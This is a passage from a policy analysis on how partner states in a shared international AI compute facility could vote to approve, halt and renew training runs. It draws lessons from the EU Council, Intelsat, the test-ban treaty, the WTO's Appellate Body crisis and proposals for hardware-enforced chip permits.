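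The EU's minimum of four blocking states works like Intelsat's "all but three" rule. It would be demanding in a small group, since four is 15% of the EU's members but 44% of nine. For decisions that only some members take part in, the EU uses a formula that adjusts when the membership or the shares change. Blocking then takes at least the smallest number of states that could hold more than 35% of the participants' population, plus one more. In the nine-partner facility, A alone has more than 35 of the 100 votes, so it would need one ally. If A were recused, 60 votes would remain, and blocking would take more than 21 of them. Two partners, such as B and C, could reach that, so the minimum would be three.

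The same devices can limit who may halt a run. The table compares them for the nine-partner facility, assuming that nobody is recused.

| Who can halt a run | Can A do it alone? | Smallest group without A | Can the five small partners do it together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three partners | No | Any three | Yes |
| Partners with 34 votes | Yes | B, C and one small partner | No |
| At least three partners, with 34 votes | No | B, C and one small partner | No |

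One vote per partner seems best for halting a run, because under either of the weighted rules the five small partners together couldn't pause a run they thought was about to go wrong. The drawback is that three small partners could misuse this power together, so the treaty has to limit how long and how often they can pause runs.

To guard against bloc voting, a drafter could require the three objections to come from at least two groups of states, much as the International Seabed Authority counts votes separately in four groups. If each of the three alliances in the earlier example voted as one, this rule would give the same results as a threshold of four, stopping 78% of dangerous runs. But the treaty would have to list which states are allied with each other. Governments may be reluctant to sign such a list, and it could be out of date within a few years.

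The EU also requires less opposition to delay a decision than to block it. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009), opponents who fall short of a blocking minority can still make the Council continue its discussions if they have 55% of the population, or of the number of states, that a blocking minority would need. For population, that is 55% of 35%, so states with a little over 19% of the EU's people are enough. The Council must then do what it can to meet their concerns "within a reasonable time".

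A small group should be able to delay a decision on a workload, but only a larger group should be able to reject the workload. A vague deadline for that decision would be dangerous in a compute facility, because the model keeps training while ministers deliberate.

### Designing a temporary halt

The closest existing model is in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which lets a state request an inspection on another state's territory. Inspectors, like a compute facility's panel, need to act before evidence disappears. The treaty has not taken effect, so nobody has tried these rules on a real dispute.

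The negotiators argued for a long time about what should happen if nobody voted. The Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE IV*, an article-by-article analysis, describes this as a choice between a red light and a green light. Some states wanted the red-light rule, under which every inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. Others wanted the green-light rule, which required a vote in favour, and some of them wanted that vote to need a two-thirds majority. Under the compromise, the Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote to approve.

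Once an inspection has started, the default switches to continuing. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, inspectors report by the 25th day, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes within 72 hours to end it. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the required vote changes, and the inspection stops unless two thirds of the Council object.

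The halt is the safeguard in a compute facility, as the inspection is in that treaty. A drafter could therefore make a halt easy to start and make the difficulty of ending it depend on the panel's findings.

| | Hold by one partner | Halt by three partners |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 72 hours | Up to 14 days |
| Limit | Two a year for each partner | Each partner may join two a year |
| What the callers must give | The warning sign and the evidence for it | The same, plus the test they want |
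| When it ends | The run resumes, unless two more partners join or the panel asks for a full halt | The run stays stopped until the partners vote to resume it |

The one-partner hold is for cases where only one partner sees a danger. That partner gets three days to convince two others or to show the panel, in confidence, evidence it can't share with its rivals. A hostile partner could use holds to waste at most six days a year, less than 2% of the facility's time. Four hostile partners acting in turn could waste 24 days, so the rules should bar a second hold on the same run for the same reason.

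The panel should be able to call a full halt without waiting for any government, because it will usually see the test results first. Within an hour of a valid call, the operator should stop the job, save the weights, and cut any network connection. If an agent is already loose on the network, the operator should probably cut the connection first. The panel must still be able to test the saved model during the halt, since otherwise the partners would know no more after two weeks than they did before.

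A request for an explanation shouldn't delay stopping a run. Under the test-ban treaty, the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, but the Council considers the inspection request during the same period. According to the analysis, waiting could let the traces of an explosion fade. With a training run, waiting would let the model finish learning an ability or give somebody time to copy the weights.

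The most important part of the design is the rule for the fifteenth day. If the run resumes automatically, its owner only has to wait, and the objectors must assemble a new majority against it. If the run stays stopped until it meets the ordinary approval threshold again, four objecting partners can end any project, even one the panel has examined and cleared.

The EU also has a useful rule for this. A proposal that doesn't come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief needs the support of 72% of the states instead of 55%, plus the usual 65% of the population. If the partners used these thresholds for restarting a halted run, without the population test, five of nine could restart a run the panel had cleared, but seven would have to agree if the panel had found a problem or hadn't finished. Three objectors could then keep an uncleared run stopped, while it would take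 five to keep a cleared one stopped. With A recused, the thresholds become five and six of eight, so the three objectors could still keep an uncleared run stopped.

If nobody changes their mind during the halt, the error rates from the first table still apply. About 5% of safe runs lose up to two weeks, and 0.09% stay stopped after the panel clears them. If the panel wrongly clears a dangerous run, the partners keep it stopped 90% of the time. In practice that rate would be much lower, because many partners would follow the panel.

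An unfinished investigation should count as a failure to clear the run, because the owner usually has the records the panel needs and will hand them over faster if delay keeps its run stopped. However, a partner that wanted to sabotage the run could try to slow the panel down, so only the panel should decide which tests are necessary.

The test-ban treaty also has penalties for frivolous or abusive inspection requests. The Executive Council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. Payment would be a bad penalty in a compute facility, because it would discourage honest governments from calling a halt when they weren't sure. If three small partners had to split the $0.5 billion cost of a two-week halt, each would owe about $170 million. A one-year suspension of the right to call halts is enough. A call that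 the panel found reasonable shouldn't count towards the yearly limit, even if the run turned out to be safe.

The test-ban treaty lets the requesting state and the inspected state take part in the Council's deliberations "without voting". That could mean both lose their votes, but one analysis explains the clause as a way for states that aren't on the Council to be heard. Under that reading, it is unclear whether a state with a seat must give up its vote. A compute treaty should state plainly that the run's owner can't vote on stopping or resuming it.

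### A kill switch for every founder

Forethought's plan appears to set the lowest possible halt threshold, one leader. Its data centres have kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding members can use. The plan doesn't say that several leaders must act together, so on a plain reading any of them could shut down the machines alone.

The rest of the plan is much less protective. The United States can approve training runs by itself, so a founder that opposed one would lose the vote. Its only options would then be to protest or to switch off a data centre, which would also stop every other job running there. The plan's draft treaty doesn't mention the switches, so it has no rules on when a leader may use them or how the machines are to be restarted.

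But Forethought wants the switches to guard against an American takeover, and a threshold of one makes more sense for that. A takeover would be fast, the other founders are all American allies or depend on American protection, and Washington might persuade most of them to do nothing. With a threshold of one, it would have to persuade all eight.

A threshold of three would still be a strong defence, because the United States would need to win over six of the eight. It would also protect much better against misuse than a threshold of one. Suppose each founder's switch has a 1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, through a hacker, a rogue official or a government in crisis. If any one of the nine switches can shut the facility down, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 8.6% a year. If three are needed and the failures are unrelated, it is less than 0.01%.

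The switches would also give their holders a lot of bargaining power. *International Security Applications* considers a similar arrangement between rival blocs, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. It expects this veto to give states that are behind leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, though it doesn't expect states to use the veto regularly. That leverage may be good between rivals who would otherwise race, but inside a shared facility, E could threaten to disable $48 billion of machines to get a trade concession, which is an extreme form of the holdout problem.

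The threat isn't always believable, since E would lose its own chip time and anger eight partners. Those same losses also make the switch a weaker protection against dangerous runs. A government that sees a 10% chance that a run is dangerous will hesitate to shut down everything, and it may assume, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do, that somebody else would already have acted if the danger were real.

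The technology could support a threshold higher than one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof processor to AI chips to enforce rules on their use. The power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Other researchers have proposed chips that need permission from all or most of a set of governments before certain training steps. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, nobody has implemented a detailed design.

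The stop mechanism matters as much as who controls it. If the chips run until they receive a stop command, a host that has seized the building can keep them running by cutting the cable that carries the command. An operating licence prevents this because the chips stop unless they keep receiving new permits. If each permit needs seven of nine signatures, any three partners can stop the facility by not signing.

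The drawback is that a broken connection, or three governments that don't answer in time, would stop the machines just as a refusal would. Longer permits reduce that risk but give a host that seizes the machines more time to use them. If the facility can complete 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a 30-day permit would let the host do about 3.3×10²⁶ FLOP before the chips stopped, around 17 times the compute used to train GPT-4. A seven-day permit would cut that to about four times GPT-4's training compute.

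## Deciding what happens when partners cannot agree

A permit that expires unless enough governments renew it determines what happens to the facility or a run if the partners reach no decision. Partners that like this default outcome have more bargaining power than those that don't, because they can refuse every alternative and wait.

Suppose partners A and B must agree on how large next year's training runs may be. A loose limit is worth 10 units to A and 2 to B, a strict one is worth 2 to A and 10 to B, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. If the chips stop without an agreement, and a stopped facility is worth nothing to either, both have good reason to accept the compromise. If last year's loose limit carries on, A will refuse any change, and if the facility falls back to the strict limit, B will refuse to loosen it. But if B has a secret programme that makes a stopped facility worth 8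 units to it, B would turn down the compromise and could get the strict limit even when the chips stop.

| If the partners don't agree | Who gains by waiting | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stops | Partners that need the facility least | One partner can close it or sell its consent |
| The last approval continues | Usually the run's owner | A dangerous run keeps going |
| The facility falls back to a safe minimum | Partners that don't want new training | Frontier work stays blocked for years |
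| The technical panel's finding stands unless all object | Whoever the panel agreed with | The panel may be wrong, or somebody may have captured it |

In 2026 the World Trade Organization (WTO) lost a rule because its members could not agree to renew it. Since 1998 they had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films, but the agreement expired unless they renewed it. The United States and the European Union wanted to make it permanent, while developing countries worried about lost customs revenue. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the agreement lapsed on 30 March after a conference in Cameroon failed to reach consensus. Because it lapsed by default, governments that wanted the freedom to charge duties didn't have to win a vote. By May, 60 of the 166 members had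 agreed on a permanent ban among themselves.

A compute treaty can set a different default for each kind of decision. A run that hasn't started should not begin until the partners agree, while an approved model that hospitals use should probably keep running. A treaty can also lower the voting threshold as time passes, as Intelsat did for some decisions after sixty days. This is a bad rule for training runs, because the owner of a dangerous run would only have to wait for the lower threshold.

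### The WTO's reverse consensus

The WTO decides most things by consensus. GATT, the older trade agreement, also settled disputes this way, which made them hard to resolve because a government that lost a case could block the ruling against it. The WTO's founders reversed the rule for disputes. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, members adopt a ruling unless they decide by consensus to reject it, and the winning side can prevent that by objecting.

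The same rule applies at each stage:

1. The complaining government holds talks with the other side. If these fail after 60 days, it can request a dispute panel, normally three experts.
2. The members must set up the panel by the second meeting that considers the request, unless they all agree not to.
3. The panel usually has six months to report, and never more than nine.
4. The members adopt the report within 60 days unless they all agree not to, or unless one side appeals.
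5. An appeal takes up to 90 days. The members then adopt the result within 30 days, unless they all agree not to.

At the WTO, one country's objection can delay a case but not stop it. On 24 November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs, and the United States refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, an American refusal alone won't block the panel.

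If a compute council copied this rule, its technical panel would decide almost everything. In the invented example, each partner votes against a dangerous run six times in ten. If the panel wrongly cleared such a run, all nine partners would vote to overturn the clearance only about 1% of the time, even if the run's owner judged it as honestly as the others. In practice, the owner would vote to keep the clearance, and it would stand.

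Reverse consensus is more useful if it applies only to refusals. The panel's finding that a run is dangerous could stand unless all the partners reject it, while a run the panel finds safe would still need the partners' approval. Suppose the panel makes mistakes as often as a single partner and approval takes six of nine votes. Adding the panel then lowers the share of dangerous runs approved from 9.9% to 4%, but raises the share of safe runs refused from 0.8% to about 7%. An overcautious panel could refuse many more safe runs, so a drafter might let seven partners overrule a refusal instead of requiring all nine.

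### An appeals court with no judges

The WTO's founders applied reverse consensus to rulings but not to appointing the people who hear appeals. The Appellate Body should have seven members on four-year terms, three of whom hear each case. The WTO's members appoint them by ordinary consensus, so any government can block a replacement.

The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, and from June 2017 the body's members left one by one as their terms ended. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, an account by Japan's trade ministry, METI, dates the breakdown to December 2019, when only one member remained. That member left about a year later. The rule on adopting reports hadn't changed, but it prevents member governments from considering a report until any appeal is over, and no appeal could now finish. A losing government could therefore stop a ruling by appealing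 to an empty body. The law firm Freshfields calls this in effect a veto.

The United States has used this veto itself. According to *WTO Dispute Settlement Body Meeting of October 26, 2020* (Stewart, 2020), the United States had appealed a panel's report on its tariffs on Chinese goods. At the time, it was still blocking appointments to the body that would have heard the appeal.

Seven years later, the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are still empty. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia presented a proposal from 132 members to start filling them, and the United States rejected it, the 102nd time the proposal had failed. The number of appeals filed with the empty body is uncertain. METI counted 26 by March 2025, but the WTO's legal director gave a total of 25 in September 2026, including four in the past year, so the two must be counting differently.

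The United States objected partly on substance. It argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline and treated its own reports as precedents. A government that can't reject a ruling will look for another way to restrain the people who write them, and the Appellate Body was vulnerable through its appointments.

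The partners in a compute facility should therefore have a legitimate way to correct their panel. For instance, a majority might be allowed to rewrite the panel's test for future runs without changing its verdict on the current one. WTO members have discussed a similar procedure for reviewing how judges had interpreted the rules, but haven't adopted it.

Use of the system fell after the breakdown. METI compares the five years before 2020 with the five after:

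| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for talks, the first step in a dispute | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes that went to a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes with an adopted panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled, withdrawn or dropped | 11 | 20 |

Some of this decline may have other causes, such as the pandemic. WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system doesn't work, and members have brought 55 new cases since 2019, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). She concedes that people are right to worry about appeals.

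In 2020 some WTO members agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reported that the scheme had 62 members covering 60.4% of world trade by September 2026. Only two appeals had gone through it by March, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, though its members also promise not to block rulings by appealing against one another to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can't hear cases. The United States, which blocked appointments to that body, hasn't joined the scheme and so isn't bound by it. Partners in a compute facility would have even less use for such a side agreement if the partner blocking appointments was also the host.

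The WTO's dispute treaty already had a way to resolve deadlocked appointments, but only for the panels that hear cases first. If the two sides can't agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them. Drafters of a compute agreement could copy this rule, but the director-general's appointment can also be blocked. The post was vacant from September 2020 to March 2021, and for part of that time the United States was blocking Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's appointment.

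Choosing experts before a dispute arises is safer than appointing them during one. The partners could agree on a large pool of experts when they sign the treaty and draw each panel from it by lot, much as the WTO's arbitration scheme draws from ten standing arbitrators. The treaty should state explicitly that experts stay in office until they are replaced, because one American complaint about the WTO's Appellate Body was that members kept hearing cases after their terms ended.

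### Chip rules that need renewing

A default can also be built into the machines. Onni Aarne and James Petrie analyse this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They start from chips with the rule-enforcing processor described earlier. A small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, controls the rules, and smaller states could share one approver. Their basic version works as follows:

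1. The factory stores a key for each approver in the processor, so that the chip can recognise their signatures.
2. To change the rules, every approver signs an update to the chip's built-in software.
3. Each update has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months. Early versions might last only one month, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly.
4. If the chip's owner hasn't installed a new update when the old one expires, the chip locks down.
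5. A majority of approvers can extend the life of the current update.

The fifth step lets a majority of approvers extend the old rules if one approver refuses to sign. Without it, any approver could shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver would use this power to extract excessive concessions.

The system is good at preventing abusive rules, since every approver must accept each new one, but it is less good at reacting to danger, because tightening a rule also needs every approver's signature. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant approver would in effect set the level of risk for everyone.

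Repeated extensions would also weaken the old rules. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a fixed FLOP limit becomes about 32% looser every three months. After a year of extensions, a developer could do three times as much under the same limit without any vote to allow it. Drafters could have each three-month extension lower the limit by 24%, which would keep the rule about as strict as when the approvers signed it. An approver that wanted a looser limit would then have a reason to negotiate.

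### Two approvers against one

When two of three approvers must sign, any two can stop the system from running by refusing to sign either an extension or a new update. Aarne and Petrie worry that the two could use this to make demands of the third. Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension shifts the problem without solving it.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can force a lockdown | Who can keep the old rules going |
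|---|---|---|
| One of three | All three together | Any one |
| Two of three | Any two | Any two |
| Three of three | Any one | All three together |

If one approver's signature were enough, any approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while keeping some of its own machines on the old ones. Aarne and Petrie therefore want to require signatures from a significant fraction of the approvers. They also note that some people might welcome two approvers being able to pressure the third, if this forced it to share benefits or accept more safety measures.

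Threatening to force a lockdown also hurts the states making the threat, because their own chips would lock. Suppose A, B and C are the approvers for the nine-partner facility, which has $48 billion of chips. A month's lockdown would cost A $400 million, B $200 million and C $100 million. B and C together would lose $300 million, less than A alone, so a default that stops everything leaves the largest user most vulnerable to the threat. Having more approvers, and an odd number of them, makes such a threat harder to organise. Two of four approvers can force a lockdown, but with nine approvers it takes five.

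Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing the approvers with a vote, in which each rule needs the support of a set number of states. They expect major states to refuse unless each has enough votes to block a proposal alone. Otherwise the other states could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or that pressed the leading developer to share its technology. A state that didn't know whether it would end up in the majority or the minority might still accept a vote without vetoes, because such a vote would also limit any other state that became too powerful.

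### Accepting the veto, with a floor beneath it

They also make a case for letting every approver keep a veto that nobody can override. AI development could affect everybody's survival, so perhaps it should proceed only with the consent of all the major parties. Such a veto is most practical if the chips used for research and development are separate from those that serve finished models to users. A refusal would then stop new training without interrupting services that rely on finished models, such as a hospital's software. In a shared facility, the partners could put the two kinds of work in different halls with different permits.

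The baseline ruleset makes a veto tolerable. It is a strict set of rules that a chip returns to when its current rules expire, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow network connection, as well as the use of models that the authorities have already confirmed as safe. Aarne and Petrie think a separate vote on extensions might be unnecessary if the baseline covered most uses apart from research and development. States might also accept being outvoted on new rules, since they could fall back to the baseline.

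One proposal is to make some approvals in the baseline irrevocable. That would protect users from a government that wants to censor a model, but it is a poor fit for a shared facility, where testers may find a serious flaw after approval. Partners in such a facility should keep the power to halt a finished model under the ordinary halt rule.

Major states would probably not accept a baseline that shut them out of frontier research indefinitely, and a partner that only wanted to run existing models could refuse new rules for years and lose little. Aarne and Petrie also expect a baseline to be technically very difficult to implement in early versions of the hardware.

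One alternative is to start strict and allow only looser rules later. After a serious incident, for example, governments might ban every large workload and then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. If they take no action, the strict rule stays in place, and nobody has to fear that a later update will take away something they already have. But the governments couldn't lower the size limit if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

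### Limits on objections

Under most of these defaults, a partner that objects gains something, even if only a delay. Drafters can reduce that gain by limiting which objections count and how long they count.

WTO members that object to a dispute report must circulate their reasons in writing at least ten days before the meeting. Under the same treaty, governments should not link complaints about separate matters, and they may oppose a proposed panelist only for "compelling reasons". Such a limit has little effect unless someone can decide which reasons are compelling.

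In a shared compute facility, a technical panel could judge partners' objections to a run. An objection would suspend the run for up to 30 days if the partner named the risk in writing, gave its evidence and described a test that would settle the question. The panel would have to reply within that time. If it found that the objection had been answered, the suspension would end and the objector would keep its ordinary vote. Objections about chip time or trade could not suspend a run.

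Because the panel decides only on the suspension and not on the vote, its mistakes do less damage.

Before a run starts, nobody can produce evidence from the finished model. A rule that demanded specific proof of danger would therefore favour approval, especially for the largest and least familiar runs. The lack of a test that could detect a suspected danger should count as a technical ground for objecting. Some partners will learn to use this ground in bad faith, but the panel can ask what test they would accept and then run it.

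Partners could also object one after another. If nine partners each used a 30-day suspension in turn, a run would wait 270 days. All objections should therefore fall within the same ten-day window, and a later objection should require evidence that didn't exist during that window.

Partners need to decide budgets and staffing separately from workloads, because a partner that can't stop a run may try to block funding or appointments for the people who examine it. The WTO's experience suggests that control over appointments can determine other decisions. When a budget is late, the safest default is to continue the old one. The European Union does this by spending up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month.

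If the partners can't agree on a new budget, continuing the old one would pay for inspectors but not for new chips. Giving the panel a fixed share of spending would make its funding more secure. If the chips cost $12 billion a year, 1% of that would give the panel $120 million without an annual negotiation. The partners would still argue about chips, but a partner couldn't weaken the safety checks by blocking new purchases.

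### The host's building and power supply

All of these rules assume that the result of a vote determines what the machines run. The host state could override a vote, because its police can enter the building, its grid supplies the electricity, and many of the staff are probably its citizens.

The host can stop any run by cutting the power, so it has a veto over every workload whatever the treaty provides. Drafters should count this physical veto when dividing up the votes. The host already has a very strong position on whether runs start, which is a good reason not to give it a written veto as well.

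A vote to halt a workload protects the other partners less than a vote against starting it, because the host may keep the machines running anyway. An expiring permit helps if the host can't renew it alone, which depends on how many signatures the permit needs. Aarne and Petrie mention a version in which one signature from any of several major states is enough, so that nobody can lose access to computing unless all of those states agree. In a shared facility, that version would let the host sign its own permits indefinitely. If a permit needs seven of nine signatures, the host needs six other partners to sign.

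The host may also keep what the facility produces. In the 1970s Iran bought an interest in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in southern France, which entitled it to a tenth of the output, and lent more than $1 billion for the project. After its 1979 revolution, Iran pulled out of the supply arrangement and later tried to claim the uranium, but France never delivered any. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991 with repayments to Iran of about $1.6 billion. Iran's share gave it no way to make the plant supply it, and a partner in an AI facility would care much more about getting the model than about getting a refund.

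How tempting would it be for a host to take over? Aarne and Petrie include a simple model of two powers deciding whether to break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an uncontrolled race is worth *U*. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the side that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability *w* if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Breaking the agreement pays when

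*U*(1 − *p*)*w* > 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the breaker has a better than 74% chance of winning. A 56% chance is enough if *U* is 2. The model covers two rivals who each have their own machines. A host that seizes the shared facility could start with far better odds, because its partners would have given up frontier machines of their own. If *U* were 1.5 and *p* were above one third, seizure wouldn't be worthwhile even for a host certain to win.

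The model probably makes agreements look slightly safer than they are. Aarne and Petrie note that states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, so the real penalty for losing a race is smaller than the penalty for catastrophe.

The other partners can do little about *U*, but they can lower *w* with short permits and a split key to the weights. They could also divide the machines between two countries. If half were on B's territory, A could seize only the other half, which would need six months instead of three for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Each half should be able to work without the other, because otherwise B would get the same physical veto as A. Partners that supply chip-making equipment could threaten to withhold replacements, but withholding them would take years to have much effect.

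### Which locks exist

Most of the hardware that would make a host obey a halt vote doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms in April 2026.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Records of chip hours, power and network use that data centres already keep | Engineers can deploy it now |
| Software that recognises training jobs from power and network patterns | Deployable now with a cooperative operator, otherwise needs more engineering |
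| Identity checks on customers who rent many chips | Needs more engineering |
| Power meters for a whole site | Deployable now as a rough check, needs more engineering to identify AI work |
| Counters on the chip that measure operations and enforce a limit | Needs research and development |

The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. They include on-chip counters, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into hardware. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations and power use, but these were designed for finding faults and would need extra logic to enforce a permit's limit. According to the paper, adapting them is the cheapest route and the weakest against a hostile state.

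Existing tools mostly help partners see what the machines are doing. Classifying software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it. These tools are more useful in a shared facility than under a global treaty, because the partners can put their own staff next to the machines. They lose most of that value if the host sends the staff home.

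The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. A single facility wouldn't have to wait for the whole market, so only the development time may matter. Even 18 months is a long delay if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, since the largest run would be about eleven times bigger by then.

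The partners would also have to trust the chips, which may come from a company in the host state. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could keep staff and cameras at the factories, and that inspectors could examine one device in every thousand in detail. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. Two rival blocs could also each supply a security processor. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the extra processor raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. If the two processors gave different answers, the chip would lock down and the work would stop, a default that suits training much better than a service that people rely on.

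The paper argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, which shows when somebody has interfered with it, rather than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors take this approach, and it suits a treaty whose members can respond to a violation. In a shared facility the response may come too late, because a host that has decided to take the machines doesn't care whether the others notice. Until the partners have tested working locks together, they could approve only runs whose results they would accept the host alone having, and relax this limit afterwards.

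## One draft rule and its rivals tested on five cases

Partners will need an article to vote under before the locks are finished. The following example is for the nine-partner facility, where A has 40 of the 100 votes, B has 20, C and D have 10 each, and E to I have 4 each.

1. A run in the council tier may start only if the technical panel has cleared it in writing and at least six of the nine partners vote for it. A partner that abstains or stays away counts as voting against.
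2. Any two partners may halt a run for 14 days by telling the panel what warning sign they saw. The operator saves the weights and stops the job within an hour. No partner may join more than two halts a year.
3. The run resumes after 14 days unless at least four partners vote to keep it stopped. If they do, it needs a new approval under clause 1.
4. The partner that proposed a run has no vote on it under clauses 2 and 3.
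5. An approval lasts 90 days. If the partners don't renew it by the vote in clause 1, a council-tier run stops and the operator saves the weights. Routine workloads carry on under the last approval.

Clause 1 lets any four partners block a run. An annex could say what the panel needs before it clears anything. Two provisions in the treaty by Scher and colleagues are worth copying. The first is that a developer risks refusal if it doesn't give the technical staff enough access to its code and data. The second is that the staff approve a list of small changes in advance, so engineers don't need permission for each one.

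Clauses 2, 3 and 5 cover matters that lawmakers have mostly neglected. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

### The cases and the rivals

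Five cases test the article:

1. A proposes a run, and the panel calls it dangerous.
2. C proposes a safe run, and B votes against it to win a trade concession.
3. The panel wrongly clears a dangerous run, and A pays other partners to vote for it.
4. A's run is under way when tests show a dangerous ability.
5. Approvals come up for renewal just after B has quarrelled with A and recalled its delegates. C, D and E have recalled theirs in support.

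The rivals are the Intelsat formulas of 1964 and 1971, a two-thirds majority with one vote per state, unanimity, and a rule requiring six votes, including A's and B's. The comparison assumes that each rival treats a frontier run as a major decision, uses the same majority to start, stop and renew it, lets the owner vote, and takes the panel's report as advice. This is a little unfair, since a drafter could add a halt clause to any of them, but it is roughly what partners would get if they copied only the voting rule.

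| Rule | 1. Chance that A's run starts | 2. C's safe run | 3. Cheapest votes for A to buy | 4. Who can stop A's run | 5. Four partners stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft article | 0% | Starts | Five small partners, $9.6 billion | Any two for 14 days, any four for longer | Frontier run stops, routine work continues |
| Intelsat 1964 | 78% | Starts | C and one small partner, $6.7 billion | Seven of the other eight, including B, C and D | A and four small partners renew everything |
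| Intelsat 1971 | 43% | Starts | Five small partners, $9.6 billion | Any six of the other eight | Everything stops |
| One state, one vote | 17% | Starts | Five small partners, $9.6 billion | Any six of the other eight | Everything stops |
| Unanimity | 0.07% | Blocked | All eight, $28.8 billion | Nobody, if A objects | Everything stops |
| Vetoes for A and B | 12% | Blocked | B and four small partners, $17.3 billion | Nobody, if A objects | Everything stops |

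The first column assumes that A votes for its own run, that the panel's warning changes nobody's mind, and that each of the other eight votes for the run 40% of the time, the invented error rate from earlier. The third column assumes that A buys a vote by paying the seller's whole share of the $48 billion facility, or $1.92 billion for a small partner.

### Getting a dangerous run approved

The weighted rules do badly in the first case because A already has almost enough votes to win. Under a simple weighted majority, A needs only 11 more votes, so three of the smallest partners are enough. The 1964 formula is barely better, requiring 12.5 more. B can supply those alone, and if B refuses, C or D can supply them with any one small partner.

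Under the 1971 rule, A needs two more partners even with B's vote. Under one vote per state or the draft article, A needs the support of five of the other eight.

The draft's 0% comes entirely from the panel, whose refusal blocks a run before anyone votes. If the panel missed a danger four times in ten, as a partner does, and made its mistakes independently, 6.9% of A's dangerous runs would start.

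In the third case the panel has already failed, and corrupting the vote under the draft rule costs no more than under one vote per state. Buying five small partners instead of three raises A's bill from $5.8 billion to $9.6 billion. A has already spent $19.2 billion on its share of the machines, so it could probably find the extra $3.8 billion if it badly wanted the run. The 1964 formula can also become cheaper to corrupt over time. If the lower margin that Intelsat used after sixty days applied to training runs, C's 10 votes would be enough, and the bill would fall to $4.8 billion.

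A has to offer much more under the rule with two vetoes, because it needs B's consent. This is one of the better arguments for reserved vetoes, although B may ask for little in return if it wants the same run or a favour on the next one.

Under the draft, A also has to keep the votes it bought. Any two of the three partners that haven't sold can halt the run for 14 days, and the three then need only one seller to change its mind to keep the run stopped. A seller that half-believed the panel when it took the money may become nervous when it sees the first test results. If all five sellers keep voting with A, the run resumes on the fifteenth day.

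### Getting a safe run refused

In the second case, B's refusal blocks C's run under the two rules that give B a veto. Under the others, the remaining partners hold 80 of the 100 votes, or eight of nine, and can approve the run without B if they all agree.

The other seven partners may not all agree, since honest partners also make mistakes. If each votes for a safe run nine times in ten, the chance that C fails to get six votes under the draft is 0.5% when B votes honestly and 2.6% when B always refuses. Refusing adds only about two percentage points to C's risk of rejection, which gives B little leverage to win a trade concession.

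B gets more leverage from clause 2. With one ally, it can halt C's run for 14 days, and they can do this twice a year. If the run uses all the chips, 28 idle days cost the partners about $920 million. C might well pay something to avoid that. The limit of two halts a year stops B from repeating the threat indefinitely, and B's ally uses up its own halts by helping.

### Stopping a run that has gone wrong

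The rivals do worst in the fourth case. The 1964 formula lets A's run continue if any two small partners back it, and some of those partners may depend on A for trade or defence. Under unanimity or the two vetoes, A alone can keep its run going.

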